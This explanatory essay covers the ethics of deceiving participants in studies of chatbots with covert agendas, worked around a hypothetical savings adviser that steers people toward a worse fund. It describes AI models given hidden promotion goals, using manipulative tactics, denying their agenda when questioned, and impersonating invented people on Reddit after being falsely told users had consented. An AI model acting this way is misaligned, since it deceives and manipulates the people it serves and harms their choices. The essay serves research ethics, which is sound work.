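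If people's existing distrust of AI worked like a warning, an actual warning should have less effect on those who distrust AI more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the effect of the warnings did not detectably vary with people's earlier trust in AI. The effect was smaller among Republicans, who were already warier, but that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.40). Both comparisons would need much larger samples to settle the question.

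A survey of the whole public may also give the wrong w. Gottfried and colleagues found that many people who don't use chatbots cite concerns about accuracy and privacy. If the wariest people avoid chatbots, wary people make up a smaller share of users than of the public. The formula should use the share among users or, better, the share of conversations in which the user is wary, because frequent users should count for more than occasional ones.

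The naive group also poses a problem because some of its members are already wary. Suppose wary people made up 20 percent of the British group that received no disclosure, and moved only 6.3 points. The others must then have moved about 14.2 points for the group to average 12.6. If half of users are wary, the estimate becomes 10.2 points instead of the 9.5 given by the simple formula. That formula exaggerates how much wariness protects the public because it counts the wary people in the naive group twice.

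The savings researchers could measure much of this instead of guessing. A month before the study, they could give people a seemingly unrelated survey on several subjects, including whether they think AI advisers push products for money. They could then compare how far wary and unwary people in the naive groups move toward Alder, using each kind of person's choices with the clean chatbot as a baseline. If wary savers move nearly as far as unwary ones, the naive result is a good estimate for both.

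## Deceiving participants: ethics, approval and debriefing

A safety test of how a chatbot affects ordinary users needs naive participants, so researchers have to withhold information from them. In the savings study, they hide the adviser's instructions about Alder and the real purpose of the experiment, and they invent two funds and a product launch. Some participants leave the chat preferring a worse fund than they would have picked alone, and nobody asked for their consent to be influenced in this way.

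### Withholding and lying

Colorado College's guidance for researchers describes deception as a continuum from incomplete disclosure, where participants hear nothing false but aren't told everything about the study's goals, to active deception, where researchers purposely mislead them. Telling participants "You will try out a chatbot that gives savings advice" is incomplete disclosure, while "You are helping to test a savings adviser before its launch" is active deception, because nobody plans to launch it. The first sentence would probably hide the purpose just as well, so the savings researchers could use it instead.

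A study that only meant to withhold information from participants can end up lying to them once the chat begins. If a saver asks the Alder chatbot whether it favors either fund and it answers no, that answer is a lie told on the researchers' behalf, even if the consent form was entirely true. In the study of hidden adverts by Tang and colleagues, one participant recalled such a denial. Researchers can instruct the model not to deceive anyone, as Akbulut and colleagues did in one condition, but a chatbot that dodges a direct question may reveal its agenda. An application for ethical approval should therefore describe how the model responds when someone asks, and include transcripts from a pilot.

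### What the rules require

The Common Rule is the main set of American rules on research with people. According to the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online text of the rule, it covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. A company that tests its own model with its own money may therefore fall outside it, though many universities apply similar standards to all their research.

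Under the Common Rule, researchers normally have to tell people the purpose of a study before they agree to join. Section 46.116(f) allows an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people, to approve a consent process that omits some of this information. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must be one that "could not practicably be carried out" without the omission (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The omission must not harm participants' rights and welfare, and participants should get the missing information afterwards whenever appropriate.

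"Minimal risk" means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The savings study should meet this standard because the money is imaginary. But the comparison with daily life is awkward for this kind of research, because if hidden promotion became common in ordinary chatbots, the same experiment would look less risky even though it treated participants no better.

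An IRB that alters consent this way still can't drop the general requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) similarly forbids deceiving people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate, and requires researchers to explain why a method without deception wouldn't work. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* has the same limit on what researchers may hide.

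To find out whether savers would refuse to join if they knew that the adviser might push a bad fund, the researchers can describe the whole study to a separate sample from the same crowdworking site and ask whether they would take part. In the British experiment on chatbot disclosures, hardly anyone left while reading the card about their chatbot. That is mildly reassuring, but participants had already started a paid task, and some of the cards disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI.

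American researchers can also use an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. These must be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to do lasting damage or cause offense or embarrassment. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a committee that advises the US health department, explains that IRB review would add little protection to these studies, because the risk is low and people have agreed in advance.

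If such a study misleads people about its nature or purposes, section 46.104(d)(3)(iii) requires them to authorize the deception beforehand. Researchers must tell people before they agree that the study will hide what it is about or mislead them about it, according to the rule as reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*. One of the rule's examples of a benign intervention is deciding how to divide a small amount of cash with someone else, which is fairly similar to dividing an imaginary $1,000 between two funds. A study like the one by Smith and colleagues, whose chatbot pushed people who wanted personal advice toward harmful beliefs, would be much harder to call harmless.

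Psychologists also have a professional code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Standard 8.07, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints in part, allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and "effective nondeceptive alternative procedures are not feasible". It forbids deceiving participants about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 also requires researchers to correct participants' misconceptions and limit any harm they learn the research has caused.

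The savings researchers could therefore delay the debriefing until the last participant has finished, to stop word from spreading, although under the code earlier debriefing is preferable. If all 800 people take part within two days, the delay protects the study and does participants little harm. If the study runs for three months, some savers might act on what the adviser told them before they learn the truth.

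Experimental economists are stricter. Many accept withholding a study's purpose but not telling participants something false, and the journal *Experimental Economics* has long refused papers that use deception. They usually object on practical grounds, because experiments with money work only if participants believe what researchers say about payment, and each lie makes the next team's instructions less credible.

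In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested whether deceiving participants affects later studies. They deceived some participants, told them so, and invited everyone to a later study. Deception changed which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. They call this qualified support for experimental economics' ban on deception.

An economist reviewing the savings study might accept silence about the adviser's instructions, but would object to telling participants that their bonus depended on the fund they chose when it didn't. A promise that researchers sincerely make and then can't keep is different. Salvi and colleagues found out after collecting their data that they couldn't deliver the eBooks, so they paid each participant the retail price of the book they had chosen. Nobody knew this while participants were choosing, so it can't have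 affected their choices.

### When a study needs deception

Under both the federal test and the psychologists' code, whether researchers may deceive participants depends on whether an honest design could answer the question. In a covert-agenda study, an honest design usually forewarns participants. If forewarned participants suit the question, as in a study of auditors, deception is not justified. It can be justified only when the question is about people who suspect nothing.

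Researchers may not need new participants to study the model's behavior, such as how often it uses guilt or false urgency, because a second model can play the user. Akbulut and colleagues ran such simulations alongside conversations with real participants and found more manipulative replies in the simulations, probably because simulated users behave differently. Simulations can therefore point to a problem, but they can't show how often it occurs with real users or whether a real person would have changed her mind.

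A particular deception can also become less necessary as evidence accumulates. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group a model with a covert goal and another group a model that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the second model's replies contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the first's, yet both models changed opinions about equally. The tactics made more difference in some of the finance and health results. Sabour and colleagues found that giving a model a list of tactics added little to the number of harmful decisions. Researchers who only want to test whether an AI can steer people now have less reason to tell it to use manipulative tactics.

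Some critics would object to deception even where no other method works. A saver who agreed to try out an adviser has not consented to covert attempts to influence her judgment. Akbulut and colleagues' account of harm supports this objection. They distinguish harm in the outcome, such as a bad choice, from harm in the process, and write that manipulation always causes harm in the process because it doesn't respect a person's ability to decide for herself. By that definition, their study harmed some of its participants, even though it exposed nobody to a real loss. They describe this harm as *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an action but can be outweighed.

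Preventing harm to people outside the study could justify deceiving participants. A company that skips the test may release a model that steers millions of users, who never consented and won't be debriefed. This is a good argument for a test whose results could stop a release or change the model, but a much weaker one for an experiment that repeats the finding that chatbots can sell people things.

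Deception can also leave people with changed beliefs and less trust in AI, as it did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. The loss of trust may have helped participants who had trusted chatbots too much, but it has harmed any who now ignore an honest assistant's advice about a fee.

### Agreeing in advance to be misled

In *Deception in the Pursuit of Science*, Wendler and Miller (2004) proposed a compromise called "authorized deception", in which researchers tell people before they join that the description of the study is deliberately inaccurate in some respect, and that someone will explain the inaccuracy at the end. Participants therefore agree to be deceived without knowing how. The Common Rule's exemption makes much the same agreement a legal condition. Brown University advises its researchers to tell people that some portions of a study "will not be explained until the study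 has ended".

For the savings study, the consent form could read: "We have left out or changed some details of this study so that your reactions are natural. We will explain them at the end. They do not affect your pay or your safety." People who read this are still naive participants, because they haven't been told that the AI may have a covert agenda.

Telling participants beforehand that the researchers will mislead them about something might still make them more suspicious. Martin and Katz (2010) tested this practice, known as authorized deception, by adding a sentence to that effect for some participants in a pain experiment. The placebo effect was about as large with the sentence as without it. That is encouraging, but such a sentence could increase suspicion even if it does not change pain relief.

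In two of the AI studies, many people agreed to deception and still missed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues obtained this agreement through a setting on the recruitment site Prolific, and Tang and colleagues through a line in their consent form. Neither study had a group that hadn't agreed to deception, so the agreement could have raised detection by a few points unnoticed.

The clean condition offers some protection here. If the sentence in the consent form makes people more likely to suspect any adviser, false alarms should rise along with detection, and sensitivity (d') need not change. The detection rate alone would then be too high. To measure the effect, the savings researchers could ask an IRB to approve two consent forms, one with the sentence and one without, and assign participants to them at random. Finding a modest rise in false alarms would take more than 400 people per form,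 all using the clean chatbot.

Agreeing to deception through a setting on a recruitment site is weaker consent than agreeing to a sentence about it in the study's consent form. Participants may have ticked the box two years ago and forgotten it, and it concerned studies in general. Recruiting only people who ticked it also selects those who don't much mind being deceived, and they may react differently from those who do. The savings researchers should put the sentence in their own form, whatever setting participants chose on the site.

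### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

The study by Akbulut and colleagues involved deception on a larger scale than any other described here. About two-thirds of its 10,101 participants talked with a model that had a covert goal. Even the control group's cards came with cover stories. The policy cards were presented as summaries of top Google results, and the health cards as reviews from focus groups.

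Several of the fictions served to make the stakes feel real. The honest alternatives in the table are suggestions.

| What participants believed | What was true | An honest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| They were beta testing an investment or health platform | They were in an experiment on manipulation | "You will discuss two options with an AI" |
| They could give part of a bonus to a civic non-profit | The researchers had invented the non-profit | A real organization that gets the money |
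| A replay of past markets would decide what their invested bonus earned | No replay took place | A real replay that sets the payment |
| They could give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement | The supplement did not exist | None that is clearly safer |

The beta test seems the easiest of these to give up. The others are harder to give up because fake stakes also protect participants. If the non-profits had been real, participants could have given money to a political cause because an AI had manipulated them, and a real supplement could have had side effects. Economists' objection to false payments therefore conflicts with the duty to limit harm.

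Researchers can give participants a real choice and let them reverse it after the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues, for example, let people reconsider their choice of book. In a policy study, participants could choose a donation to a real organization, learn what the AI had been doing, and then confirm or cancel the donation before any money is sent. If researchers use an invented charity, they should return whatever participants gave up for it.

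The health study has a further problem because participants picked whichever of sleep, digestion and inflammation concerned them most. Someone with real insomnia could spend the session hearing about a remedy that doesn't exist. The debriefing can explain that the supplement was invented, but a person may still leave with a new belief about which kind of remedy is worth its side effects. The policy experiments carry a similar risk, because they concerned real political questions and the model argued for a side chosen at random.

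The company's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. A company has an interest in how tests of its own model turn out, so independent chairs are a real safeguard, though a weaker one than a fully external board. Readers could judge this safeguard more easily if companies that review their own studies published who sits on the board, what it decided and what changes it asked for.

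The compulsory quiz after the video and text debriefing is a good idea, because many people who have finished a paid task will click through a page of text to collect their money. The quiz shows that participants understood what had happened to them, but not whether their opinions returned to what they had been. The main results include no measurement of beliefs after the debriefing.

### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

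Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users didn't know that they were in an experiment or that AI had written some of the replies. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics to help tailor the reply. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow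 the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the outcry, the researchers agreed not to publish, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

The team argued that the study was important and that it would have been impossible to run if users knew about it. They were probably right that it required secrecy, at least if the aim was to see how AI persuades people who don't know they are in a study. But necessity can't be the only test. If it were, the most invasive designs would be the easiest to justify, because consent would spoil them most.

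DeepMind's participants knew that they were in a study and talking to an AI. They were paid, and every session ended with an explanation. A Reddit user who described something painful and got sympathy from an invented victim had none of this. Many people who only read the comments can't be debriefed and will never find out about the deception.

The Zurich team also told its model that the users had given informed consent, which was false. Salvi and colleagues put a similar statement in a system prompt, but their participants had at least agreed to take part in deception studies. A model may refuse to manipulate people until someone tells it that those people have consented. Reviewers should therefore check that the system prompt matches the consent form.

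The moderators pointed to OpenAI's method as an alternative. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using posts from the same forum, but it recruited people to rate the replies and never posted them. Researchers can use this method to test whether AI arguments persuade better than human ones, which was a large part of what the Zurich team wanted to know, though not whether the person who wrote a post would have changed her mind.

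### Does debriefing undo the influence?

A debriefing is supposed to leave people no worse off than before. Salvi and colleagues give a partial test of this. At first, only 30 to 39 percent of people kept their book. Once they knew about the promotion, that share fell by about 5 percentage points, so around one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up. In the group that used an ordinary search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

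The other six may have kept their books for good reasons. The promoted books were a random selection, so they were no worse than the rest, and people could exchange theirs only for a dollar, not for another title. The result therefore shows that people mostly stand by a harmless choice, but not what happens when the promoted option is plainly bad, as Alder is.

Smith and colleagues provide a harder test, since their chatbot's advice served a harmful aim. In the first stage of the debriefing, they told everyone about the manipulation and the hidden aim, then asked people to rate the advice again. People who had seen no flags during the chat still rated it more favorably than people who had seen them, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Learning the truth afterwards seems to have had less effect than learning it during the chat. But part of the gap may be due to the flags also pointing out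 particular phrases, and people may have stayed close to the ratings they had given a few minutes earlier. The researchers didn't ask again about the belief the chatbot had promoted.

Psychologists have known for decades that people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, had people try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The researchers then told them the scores were fictitious. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. A debriefing that also explained how impressions can survive after their basis has gone mostly removed people's false beliefs about themselves.

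Corrections can also fix a false belief without fully removing the attitude it created. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson showed people false claims about political candidates and immediately corrected the claims. People accepted the corrections, but their opinion of the candidate stayed lower than if they had never seen the claim. A saver might accept that the adviser was rigged and still have a vague sense that Alder's managers are good in a crisis.

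A covert agenda may be harder to correct than a false claim, because the chatbot can mislead people with true statements. If the stories about calm managers were accurate, the researchers have to tell participants what the adviser left out. They could explain, for example, that if both funds grew by 6 percent a year before fees, $1,000 would become about $1,553 in Alder after ten years and about $1,741 in Birch. Sabour and colleagues took this approach, explaining the best option in each scenario as well as the aim of the study. Debriefing is harder for political questions, which may have no correct answer. In those cases, researchers should present the strongest arguments the AI left out.

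The savings researchers can check whether their debriefing worked by having everyone choose a fund again. They should compare the Alder group with debriefed people who used the clean chatbot. Suppose 60 percent of the naive Alder group and 35 percent of the naive clean group chose Alder before the debriefing, and 41 and 33 percent did afterwards. The gap has shrunk from 25 points to 8, so about a third of the influence is left. But with 200 people per group, the margin of error on the 8 points is more than 9 points either way. The remaining gap is therefore not statistically significant, but researchers shouldn't conclude from this alone that the debriefing worked.

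An immediate check is also too easy to pass, because people have just read which fund is better. A follow-up a few weeks later, with two new funds and no mention of the first study, would show whether they had gone back to treating fees as unimportant. Persuasion by AI can last that long. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that more than a third of the effect on political attitudes remained after a month.

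### A procedure for the savings study

Put together, the rules and the evidence suggest the following steps.

1. **Justify each deception separately.** The application lists every false or missing statement, including what the chatbot may say when someone questions it, and explains what would go wrong if participants knew the truth. The invented product launch would not survive this step.
2. **Limit the stakes.** The money stays imaginary, or the study uses a small bonus that nobody can lose. Any real choice remains reversible until after the debriefing. The chatbot doesn't ask for personal details or discuss a participant's actual savings.
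3. **Exclude people the study could hurt.** Sabour and colleagues screened out people with reported physical or mental health conditions. The savings researchers might exclude those in serious debt or with a gambling problem. This has a scientific cost. In the financial tasks that Sabour and colleagues used, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option, so screening can remove the people a real chatbot would affect most. The paper should say that its estimate doesn't apply to them.
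4. **Ask for authorization.** The consent form says that some details are missing or inaccurate and that an explanation will follow. Participants can leave at any point and keep their pay.
5. **Debrief everyone at once.** The text names the fund the adviser was promoting, shows how it did so, supplies the figures on fees and warns that a first impression can survive a correction. People who used the clean chatbot learn that theirs had no such instructions, so that they don't go away distrusting honest advice. A short quiz checks that people have understood.
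6. **Recheck the beliefs.** Everyone chooses a fund again straight after the debriefing, and a random subset does so again a month later.
7. **Offer to delete the data.** This comes after the debriefing, when people know what they are deciding about, and costs them no pay. The researchers report how many people in each group accept.
8. **Act on what the follow-up finds.** If debriefed savers still lean toward Alder, the researchers write to everyone who used that chatbot with a fuller explanation, and don't use the same debriefing again. They also decide before the study begins how many complaints or signs of distress would make them stop it early.
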